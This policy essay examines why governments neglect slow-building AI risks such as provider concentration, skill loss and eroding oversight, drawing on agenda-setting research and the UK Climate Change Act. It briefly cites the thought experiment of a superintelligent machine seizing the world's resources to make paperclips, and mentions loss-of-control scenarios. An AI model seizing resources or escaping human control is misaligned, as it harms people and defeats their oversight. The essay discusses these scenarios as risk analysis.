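# Keeping slow-building AI risks on the agendas of leaders who act only in crises

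## What slow-building AI risks are and who would have to act on them

Slow-building AI risks grow in small steps, none large enough to force a decision. For example, a hospital's doctors lose practice at a task that software now performs, or a ministry moves one more service onto the same supplier's systems. By contrast, an acute crisis, such as a terrorist attack or a national power cut, is sudden and visible, and leaders feel they must respond within days or weeks. Governments have faced slow risks before, especially in climate policy and pandemic preparedness, and have tried to keep regular attention on them through legal deadlines, recurring scientific reports, agreed warning thresholds, protected budgets and permanent offices for long-term thinking. Some of these measures now have counterparts in AI governance, while others have only been proposed.

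The UK government distinguishes acute from chronic risks in its planning. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as "discrete, time bound events that require a sudden emergency response". Chronic risks wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years, and the guide's examples include AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the growing ability of microbes to survive medicines). Officials score an acute risk for its likelihood over the next two or five years and for its impact on a scale of one to five. They found such scoring less useful for lasting, system-wide problems, so the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), which covers 26 chronic risks, relies on scenarios and on maps of how one risk feeds another. AI as a chronic risk therefore has no position of its own on the chart planners use to compare risks such as a flood and a cyber attack.

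### The creeping crisis

Political scientists use the term "creeping crisis" for a slow threat that authorities can see but still fail to deal with. Such a crisis threatens values that a society widely shares, or the systems that keep the society alive. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) described the idea, and their book *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021) developed it further.

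A slow-building risk develops over time and space, often at an uneven pace, with short bursts, standstills and even reversals. Small faults are hard to notice in complex systems, and they can spread undetected between systems that depend closely on one another. The risk may also start far away, as when war in Syria contributed to a border crisis in Europe in 2015.

Slow-building risks produce precursor events, such as forest fires in the case of climate change and data breaches in the case of personal information accumulating in private hands. People can easily mistake each event for an isolated incident. A competent response may even do harm, because concern fades once the symptom is gone while the cause keeps growing.

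Attention to a slow-building risk varies over time and between experts, the media and politicians. Dutch experts warned about organised crime for years, but it did not become a political priority. In September 2019 an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home, and within a day politicians were calling for a broad response.

Finally, authorities respond only in part, or too little. Boin and colleagues attribute this partly to unclear responsibility. Regulators handle risks that everyone agrees are risks, and emergency managers take over when something goes wrong, so neither group is clearly in charge of a creeping crisis.

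The concept of a creeping crisis is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. AIDS, the 2015 migration crisis and Covid-19, all prominent examples in this work, did erupt. Boin and colleagues accept that other threats stall or recede, and that stepping in too early can be counterproductive. Calling an AI trend a creeping crisis is therefore a reason to watch it, but doesn't prove that it will end in disaster.

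### Accumulative AI risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction among existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe. A well-known thought experiment imagines a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips that seizes the world's resources to make more of them. In Kasirzadeh's alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller AI harms weaken society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

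The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts (one system or many), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular clusters of sectors) and how fast it develops. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have eroded public trust. Automated trading has made markets volatile, automation has removed a large share of jobs, and internet-connected household devices give attackers thousands of ways in. None of this threatens civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already fragile markets, unrest follows, and disinformation deepens the divisions that hinder efforts to restore order. Governments facing emergencies at home cannot coordinate internationally, and regional conflicts widen into wars.

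In a sturdier society, the same attack might have been a severe but temporary emergency. The scenario is useful because it places the danger in the years before the blackout, but it is a thought experiment with no probability attached. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and validate the models and warning signals that would show a society nearing such a threshold.

### Gradual disempowerment

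A slow AI risk may also involve no final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve human interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They put more weight on the systems' dependence on people. Economies, cultures and states have always needed human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people reasonably able and willing to contribute.

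Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Payment for labour has stayed near 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending has recently been near 70 percent. Culture also depends on people. Ideas and customs live in human minds, so a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictatorship needs guards, who can refuse an order. Countries that live on oil revenue give a hint of what happens when this dependence weakens, because their governments can listen less to citizens whose taxes they do not need.

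AI could weaken all of these ties. A company that keeps people involved in every decision may lose business to a rival that does not, and states face similar pressure from other states. As wages shrink, consumers would have less influence over what the economy produces. Governments could come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on earnings, and could use software to do the work of clerks and police officers who once had discretion. AI systems can also write, select and spread cultural works, including ones that do their human audience no good.

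Remedies in one area can worsen problems in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Households keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on the state, which no longer needs their work. That need used to be one of the supports for their political rights, which are now almost all that protects their interests. Companies, meanwhile, can spend part of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion. All of this can happen without an AI system malfunctioning or seeking power, and output may grow throughout, so the usual economic statistics would look healthy.

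In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, counts only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce opposition, conflict and changes of course, which the scenarios mostly leave out. The criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that the means of resistance would also come under pressure, but they do not show that this pressure would overcome resistance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also sets a demanding test for permanent disempowerment, requiring both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to regain it. It adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. These objections make the worst outcome less certain. They also mean that political attention can affect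 the outcome, because protest and corrective legislation are among the things that could halt the drift.

### Four risks that build up slowly

The end states are speculative, but several steps towards them are ordinary events that anyone can observe. Dependence on a few providers is perhaps the plainest case. The UK government reports in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* that two companies held 70 to 90 percent of the country's cloud computing market in 2023. As customers sign more contracts with one supplier, store more data with it and get used to its systems, leaving becomes more expensive. Every contract renewal is a sensible purchase, so no single day stands out. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warned that reliance on a handful of very large infrastructure companies could spread governance failures across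 many AI systems at once.

Some of the purchases that make buyers dependent on a provider, and so vulnerable if it fails, also concentrate power. That power matters when the provider is doing well and can set terms, and it builds up as the provider accumulates capital, data, computing capacity and political access. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes a possible future in which dominant firms threaten to relocate unless governments grant them low taxes and light regulation. A company can reach that position through investments and product launches that are each lawful and unremarkable, and a government may discover how little room it has to refuse only when it tries.

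People lose skills when they stop practising them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that when AI advice is usually right, following it is rational in each decision, but the habit removes the practice through which people become experts. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who followed experienced doctors after their clinics introduced routine AI assistance. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4 percent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. An earlier randomised trial had also found no detection benefit from this class of tool, which complicates the explanation that doctors came to depend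 on its help. Research on pilots offers firmer support. Automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose a failure. The loss of such skills has no clear date and may be noticed only when the automation stops.

Human oversight can weaken while the formal procedure stays in place. AI systems produce more work than people have time to check, and the backlog of work that nobody has properly examined grows. At one company, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the volume of software changes grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. Someone still clicks "approve", so the record of approvals looks much as it did before, and the organisation never decides to stop supervising.

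Slow-building harms are also hard to prove. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) examine harm from repeated chatbot use and point to problems of attribution and measurement that apply more widely. If a person becomes isolated while using an AI assistant, their use of it may be a cause of the isolation, a response to loneliness, or both. Investigators can copy and inspect a single dangerous answer, but they have no comparable record of a gradual change in someone's judgement. Li and colleagues also caution that repeated use can be helpful, and that anyone who alleges harm must specify the harm and test for it.

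### How a slow risk can end suddenly

"Slow" describes how a risk builds up and gives little indication of how it ends, how severe it is or how far away it is. An older typology of crises, which Boin and colleagues reproduce, sorts them by speed of onset and speed of closure, not by severity. Experts had predicted a new pandemic for years before Covid-19 closed schools and borders within weeks.

The UK government's planning also recognises that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. Officials responsible for entries in the National Risk Register must now provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks contribute to sudden events. The 2026 edition adds a risk called "digital resilience failure", which draws on the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from one security company disabled computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. AI did not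 cause the outage, but it shows how reliance on the same product can build for years before its effects suddenly become visible.

Slow risks can also make each other worse. An outage at an AI provider that would otherwise be an inconvenience for a hospital becomes an emergency if the staff have lost the skill to work without AI. A gradual process also doesn't have to take generations. Kulveit and colleagues note that economies, cultures and states have changed radically within a few years before.

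### The bodies that would have to act

Several kinds of institution share responsibility for such risks. Cabinets set a government's priorities and decide which ministry leads. Legislatures write the laws, vote the money and question ministers. Regulators can use only the powers that legislation gives them. In Britain, for example, a 2024 law gave the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over the most powerful digital firms. AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) and advise governments on their findings. Their role is mainly technical, and they generally cannot order a company or ministry to do anything.

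International bodies have less power to compel action. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue among governments. A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The host government shapes each summit's programme, and the declarations have no legal force. Material that circulates at this level does cover slow risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, lists effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks.

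Leaders can decide on a matter only once it is on their agenda, the short list of questions that a government or other body is actively deciding at a given time. Political scientists say an agenda has a limited "carrying capacity", meaning it can hold only so many questions at once. A slow-building risk usually has to get onto the agenda through routine work. An adviser writes a paper, a ministry accepts responsibility for the subject, and a minister agrees to spend time and political capital on it. Pressure from legislators, regulators or journalists can help at any stage. An acute crisis can skip most of these steps.

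Two written questions in the UK Parliament, put to different departments on 20 February 2026, show where a slow-building risk can stall. The first, to the Cabinet Office, was whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. Five days later, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The second, to the technology department, was what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI. In early March, Kanishka Narayan (2026) described a long-term, science-led approach in an answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*. Both ministers answered promptly, and dividing work between departments is normal. But one department keeps the national list of emergencies and another holds much of the expertise on AI, so someone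 has to bring risks that fall between them to the attention of both.

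## Why leaders attend to sudden events and not to trends

A slow-building risk that reaches a minister still competes with everything else in that minister's day. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner gave a well-known account of this competition in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Their account starts from the fact that a person can attend seriously to only a few matters at a time. Cabinets and legislatures share much of this limit, since their members have to settle major questions together and more or less in turn.

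Governments partly get around the limit on leaders' attention by delegating. Thousands of officials work on different issues at the same time, such as fisheries, passports and hospital computers, and they can make small adjustments without senior approval. Larger changes, such as a new law or a big shift in spending, have to go through the few people at the top. A specialist unit may therefore follow an AI risk closely for years while the government as a whole does almost nothing about it.

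### How a signal gets through

Leaders constantly receive information about problems from statistics, lobbyists, journalists and their own officials. Jones and Baumgartner argue that the attention leaders give this information is out of proportion to its importance. They watch a few indicators and neglect the rest until one signal becomes too strong to ignore. Then they focus on it intensely, discover how much the situation has changed, and may try to make up for years of inaction at once.

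A signal has to pass a threshold because change meets resistance. Some of the resistance is mental, as people hold on to a familiar understanding of a problem. The rest, which Jones and Baumgartner call institutional friction, comes from rules and procedures such as committee stages and vetoes. A sudden disaster can overcome both kinds, because everybody sees it at the same moment and a leader who stays silent looks negligent. A trend doesn't get everybody's attention at once, even if it does as much harm in total.

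A trend is sure to cross the threshold eventually only if someone keeps comparing the present with a fixed starting point. Suppose the success rate of a hospital's specialists when they work without software falls by one percentage point a year. A sudden drop of ten points would alarm the managers. If the same drop is spread over a decade, each annual report shows a change of one point, which could easily be chance, and newer staff have never known the higher rate.

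### The evidence from budgets

Jones and Baumgartner looked for traces of this behaviour in public spending. They adjusted US federal budget figures since the late 1940s for inflation, calculated how much each category of spending changed from year to year, and plotted all the changes together. Most changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and moderate changes were rarer than in a bell curve.

A bell curve tends to arise when many independent influences add up and none of them dominates. If officials took in every relevant signal and adjusted each budget in proportion, budget changes should roughly follow a bell curve, with plenty of moderate adjustments. If officials act only when a need passes some threshold, the moderate adjustments disappear. For example, if the need for a programme grows by one unit a year, a government that responds in proportion adds one unit every year for ten years.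 A government that waits until the unmet need reaches ten units gets to the same level of spending by adding nothing for nine years and then ten units at once. A chart of hundreds of such programmes would have a tall spike near zero and long tails on either side, which is the shape that Jones and Baumgartner found.

Large jumps in spending could simply follow large events, such as wars, and mixing calm programmes with volatile ones in the same chart also produces a spike and long tails, so the shape alone does not prove the explanation. Comparing stages of government helps to separate these possibilities. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) used several decades of records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found more friction at later stages of the policy process in each country. This fits the idea of a threshold, since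 raising a subject takes much less agreement than passing a law or moving a budget. The same wars and recessions affect every stage, so events alone cannot easily explain the difference.

Researchers still disagree about whether to keep L-kurtosis, the traditional measure of how peaked and long-tailed a set of changes is, or replace it with other statistics (Workman and Thomas, 2024). In 2009, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues called the budget pattern a "general empirical law", based on evidence from European and North American democracies. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke (2019) urges caution about the related claim that political changes follow power laws, a family of long-tailed distributions that appeal to researchers partly because they hint at a general law. Fatke points out that political scientists have rarely tested for them rigorously.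 A safer claim is that budgets in these countries mostly move in small steps, with occasional leaps. This pattern doesn't show how strong a signal about AI would have to be to cause a leap, or when one might come.

### The issue-attention cycle

Getting past the threshold doesn't secure a lasting place on the agenda. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to domestic problems usually passes through five stages:

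1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public becomes interested.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967. People are shocked by the problem and confident that society can solve it fairly soon.
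3. People then realise the cost of progress. A solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices, often because the arrangement that causes the problem also benefits millions. Cars cause smog and congestion, for example, but they also let people travel.
4. Public interest gradually declines. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
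5. In the post-problem stage, the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals. Offices and programmes from the period of alarm usually survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, founded during the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, was still there after poverty had faded as a central public issue.

Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do generally harm a minority much more than everyone else, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Dependence on a few AI providers fits the last two conditions well, since customers like the service and contract renewals are dull to watch on television. Downs's account of the first stage fits less well, because he had in mind old problems such as poverty and racism, which were at their worst before the public noticed them. A risk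 that is still growing gets worse the longer the public takes to become alarmed.

Downs relied on his own observation and did not measure attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on changes in the organisation of the US federal government. It sorted 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation by subject and decade. Almost every subject had at least one clear peak. The environment had 67 percent of its activity in the 1970s, while natural resources, the least concentrated subject, had 29 percent in its busiest decade. The peaks came when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

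In the five policy areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, activity fell after the peak decade but was still on average 66 percent higher than before it. Much of the later work rebuilt what the first wave had set up. In commerce, for instance, replacements made up 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. These figures support Downs's claim that institutions outlast the enthusiasm behind them. However, they are only a rough guide to attention, because a reorganisation can move an office without changing its work, and ten-year periods are too long to show how fast interest fades.

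Public alarm is not inevitable either. Nisbet (2006) applied a model of attention cycles to 25 years of coverage of plant biotechnology in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. The technology remained far less controversial in the United States than in the rest of the world. Since a technology can cause a major political controversy in one country and remain a matter for specialists in another, it is unwise to count on the public eventually becoming alarmed about AI.

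### Competing news and disaster relief

Severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so it is hard to show that the coverage itself changes what governments do. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) addresses this problem by testing whether disaster victims were less likely to receive American aid when unrelated events filled the news.

Two storms in India illustrate how competing news can affect disaster relief. In May 1999 a storm reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the evening broadcasts had covered a storm of similar size. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a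 disaster, which opened the way to relief.

Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US foreign disaster office sent help in 19 percent of cases, and network television covered roughly 10 percent. To measure how much other news competed with each disaster, Eisensee and Strömberg used the dates of the Olympic Games, which don't affect how severe a disaster is. They also counted the minutes that each evening's news gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster.

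A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. A disaster in the busiest news period in the sample needed almost six times as many deaths as one in the quietest. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that, across all disasters, coverage raises the chance of relief by 16 points at most. For borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening, the estimate is around 70 points, though with a wide margin of error.

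Slow disasters have trouble getting news coverage. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, said that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes or volcanoes. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how many people each type of disaster must kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one person, other things being equal. The table shows their estimates for seven types of disaster and the share of each type that received US relief.

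| Type of disaster | Share in the news | Deaths needed for equal coverage | Share receiving relief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The ranking is more reliable than the exact ratios, because the sample contains only 38 food shortages and the calculation magnifies small errors. Moving the food-shortage estimate by one standard error, a normal amount of statistical uncertainty, changes 38,920 to about 7,500 or about 200,000. The last column shows that droughts received relief more often than earthquakes did, although they got little television coverage. The droughts in the sample were also much deadlier on average, but they still show that a slow disaster can get officials' attention without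 much of it.

Big news might distract officials directly, in which case television coverage would have little to do with the result. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by removing the busiest third of news periods in each year. The estimates stayed similar in size, but with less data several were no longer statistically significant. The distinction hardly matters for the question of agendas, since distracted officials are also a case of limited attention. Applying the result to AI is less certain, because Eisensee and Strömberg expect the media to influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, where people have more direct information.

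### What voters reward

Elections give politicians another reason to wait for a disaster before acting. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They tracked changes within each county and accounted for the national swing in each election.

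Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1 percent, or about $6.7 million, reduced later damage by about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within one four-year election cycle. The total rises to about $15 when it includes benefits in later years, with allowances for interest and for wear on flood defences and other projects.

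Those numbers are averages, and the standard error on the $7.37 implies a wide range, from about $1.60 to $13. An extra dollar would probably also save less than the average dollar, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. On the other hand, the damage figures cover only property and crops. A 2018 report by the National Institute of Building Sciences, which Magontier cites in work on media coverage and disaster preparation, also counted deaths, injuries and interrupted business. It estimated that 23 years of federal grants saved about $6 per dollar spent. Both estimates suggest that prevention is well worth its cost, even though politicians have little electoral reason to fund it.

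Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, or only 1 cent excluding firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism. Electoral incentives may not fully explain this change. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the shift toward relief came partly from criticism of the government's treatment of victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. But there are other signs of electoral motives. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, and *Make It Rain* (2011) cites evidence that presidents favour battleground states when they grant disaster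 assistance.

Impatience does not seem to be the main reason why voters ignore preparedness. They gave no credit even for projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that provided shared benefits, such as debris removal. Preparedness nearly always provides shared benefits. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little for Healy and Malhotra to tell whether voters would reward preparedness that reached them personally.

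Whether voters are being foolish is also disputable. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, 2023) describes the question of whether voters are rational enough as central to debates about electoral democracy. A voter can see how a government handles a flood, and may learn more about its competence from that than from economic statistics with many causes. A levee that prevents a flood gives voters no such evidence, because nobody sees the damage it prevented. Politicians have the same incentive to neglect prevention whether or not voters are being foolish.

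A catastrophe can make voters care about preparedness, at least for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of the city's residents placed repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real fall may have been smaller, but it resembles the decline that Downs described.

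### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Leaders have some reason to ignore weak signals, since most come to nothing. A minister who treated every worrying trend as an emergency would have no time for real emergencies. This is easy to forget after a disaster, because inquiries collect the warnings that officials missed, and hardly anyone records the ones they rightly ignored. Leaders can also overreact. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have received too much attention because it was so visible.

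The low success rate of warnings is a good argument against responding fully to every one, but a poor argument against investigating them. Suppose that one warning in twenty is correct, that a missed threat causes a loss of 100 units, and that a full response uses 20 units and prevents the whole loss. Responding fully to every warning would prevent an average loss of 5 units per warning but use 20, so ignoring them all would be better. If an investigation that uses 1 unit can establish which warnings are correct, investigating every warning and responding only to the correct ones produces an average net gain of 3 units per warning over ignoring them all.

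When a risk builds slowly, the timing of the investigation matters. Waiting often brings better evidence, but it can also make a response more expensive, as when a ministry moves more of its services onto one supplier's systems. If the cost of a full response in the example rises from 20 to 90 units, acting on a true warning saves only 10 units on balance. Since only one warning in twenty is true, the average benefit is half a unit, which is less than the investigation costs. By then, the minister who does nothing may be making a sensible decision, but only because nobody investigated earlier.

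### Four causes of neglect and their remedies

Leaders neglect slow risks for at least four reasons: they have little time, voters give them little reward for acting, the warning signs are ambiguous, and no one is responsible for the risk. Researchers have measured how competing news and electoral reward affect disaster policy, but the evidence for the last two reasons comes more from examples. Nobody has worked out how much each reason contributes to the neglect of AI risks. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

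Because leaders have little time, slow-building risks need a reserved place on their agendas. A date fixed by law or a recurring report can bring a subject before leaders even when the news is about something else. Such a requirement cannot make them want to act, and a minister with little to gain from acting can note the report and move on.

Where leaders neglect prevention because voters don't reward it, governments can protect its funding from yearly political contests. They can also make prevention easier for voters to see. In the late 1990s the US emergency agency tried this with Project Impact, which gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra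 treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. An AI equivalent would need a similarly visible benefit, which is difficult when the aim is to preserve a skill or the option of changing suppliers.

When signals are ambiguous, officials need better measurements and should agree in advance on what reading will start a review. For example, doctors' detection rates fell after their clinics introduced AI, and the fall has several possible explanations. Without an agreed trigger, officials may argue again over whether there is a problem each time a new figure comes out. An agreed trigger requires them to investigate while the cause is still uncertain. It should be set against a fixed baseline, because a slow decline may not set it off if each reading is compared only with the one before.

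If no one is responsible for a slow-building risk, a named minister or office needs the duty to follow it and enough authority to bring it to those who can act. Better data won't help much if no one has to read it, as with creeping crises that neither regulators nor emergency managers treat as their job. A permanent foresight unit can monitor the risk, but it usually can't change a law or move a budget, so a department with those powers must also be required to respond to the unit.

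## Laws that force a decision on a fixed date

A legislature can create a statutory duty to report, respond or decide by a given date. The best-studied law of this kind is the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, which has been in force long enough for researchers to count how often ministers accepted the advice they received under it.

### How the Climate Change Act works

The Act's target for 2050 was at first an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels and, since 2019, has been net zero. A target several decades away puts little pressure on the minister in office today, so the Act also requires five-year carbon budgets, each capping the country's total emissions for that period. Parliament has to set each budget about twelve years before it begins. This gives companies time to plan power stations and factories around it, but it also lets MPs vote for a cap knowing that most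 of the work will fall to later governments.

Each budget starts with advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent body with a chair, eight members and a staff of about 30. *Advising national climate policy makers* (Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, 2022) lists nine matters that the Committee must take into account, including climate science, technology, energy policy and the state of the economy. Ministers then propose a budget. Smeeton's *Analysis*, a briefing from a British energy think tank, explains that they can set it higher or lower than the Committee recommends. If they do, they must publish their reasons. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the budget before it becomes law.

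The Committee also reports to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course, and the government must respond. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova and Fankhauser, 2018) notes that the Committee has no power to change policy. It relies on the strength of its analysis and on the embarrassment a critical report may cause. A parallel cycle covers adaptation, or preparing for floods, heatwaves and other effects of a warmer climate. The government assesses these risks every five years and then publishes a programme for dealing with them, and the Committee reports on its progress every two years.

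Campaign groups can go to court if they think ministers have broken the Act. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a speaker said that the High Court had twice ruled the previous government's plan unlawful. In 2022 the court found that ministers had not shown how their policies would add up to the required cuts. In 2024 it rejected the replacement, largely because the minister had assumed without good grounds that every policy would achieve its full cuts. Judges can make ministers write a better plan but cannot choose its policies.

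This routine has continued through several emergencies. The UK government's *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016), a list that officials keep up to date, includes a response for every year from 2019 to 2025, including during the pandemic and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Act normally requires a response by 15 October, but ministers can extend the deadline. The UK government (2025) published its answers to that year's 43 recommendations on 29 October.

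### A vote about 2038 in the middle of an energy crisis

The Act required the government to decide on the seventh carbon budget by the end of June 2026. By then the war in Iran had caused the second surge in fossil fuel prices in four years, and the Conservatives and Reform UK wanted weaker renewable energy targets and more drilling in the North Sea. The government would have had good reasons to wait if it could have chosen the date itself.

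On 2 June the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed capping emissions at 535 million tonnes for the years 2038 to 2042, or 107 million tonnes a year, about 87 percent below 1990 levels. The UK emitted an estimated 407 million tonnes in 2025, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). The Conservative energy spokeswoman, Claire Coutinho, warned that the target would make the country "weaker, poorer" and raise energy bills (*The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut*, an Associated Press report in The UK News).

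On 23 June, the House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about the carbon budget's effects on energy prices, industry and farming (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). A regret amendment records an objection but does not block the measure.

MPs approved the budget the next day by 329 votes to 93. The party breakdown in TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows how far the consensus has broken down since 2008, when only a handful of MPs voted against the Act. The 93 opponents included all 85 Conservatives and all six Reform UK members who voted. The supporters were 264 Labour MPs, 50 Liberal Democrats and 15 members of smaller parties or independents. The Act determined when MPs had to decide, but the result was hardly in doubt because Labour held 403 of the 650 seats.

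The junior minister Katie White opened the debate on the hottest June day ever recorded in the UK. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Climate change* (2026), she spoke of the "temptation to focus on the immediate crisis" and postpone difficult decisions. The heat made her speech more vivid, but the vote would have taken place without it.

A law can make Parliament reach a decision by a fixed date, but it does not guarantee much debate, and most members may pay little attention. In 2021 the UK's sixth carbon budget went through a small committee without a full debate in the House of Commons. The seventh got half a day in the main chamber, but only because ministers agreed to it a few weeks beforehand (Cooper 2026, *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget*).

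### How much of the advice ministers accept

The yearly reports seem to have kept climate change under discussion between crises. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) covers every mention of the Committee in the UK Parliament from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the Committee's analysis, and its influence grew over the decade. Politicians mostly cited it as trusted information, often to hold the government to account or to argue for more ambitious policy. They also used it in debates outside the carbon budgets, such as those on energy policy and flood defence spending.

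Mentions measure attention and do not show that anyone acted. Their growth could also partly reflect interest in climate change that would have risen without a committee. Fankhauser is also a former member of the Committee. Lord Deben, who chaired the Committee and sat in the House of Lords, did little to inflate the count, as he accounted for only 5.8 percent of the mentions that Averchenkova and Fankhauser counted in 2018.

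A second line of research examined the government's written responses. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) found responses to 592 of the 700 recommendations in the Committee's progress reports between 2009 and 2020, and classified each as an acceptance, a rejection or a non-committal answer. The government accepted 23 percent. According to CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research from a British research centre, only 2 percent of those acceptances were in full, which would be about three recommendations in twelve years.

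| | Cutting emissions | Adaptation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations made | 511 | 189 |
| Recommendations answered | 484 | 108 |
| Accepted, at least in part | 22% | 27% |
| Non-committal answer | 31% | 24% |
| Rejected | 47% | 49% |

Most of the unanswered recommendations were about adaptation, and the government only began answering those in 2015. From then on, officials had to respond to each one in writing, even if only to refuse it.

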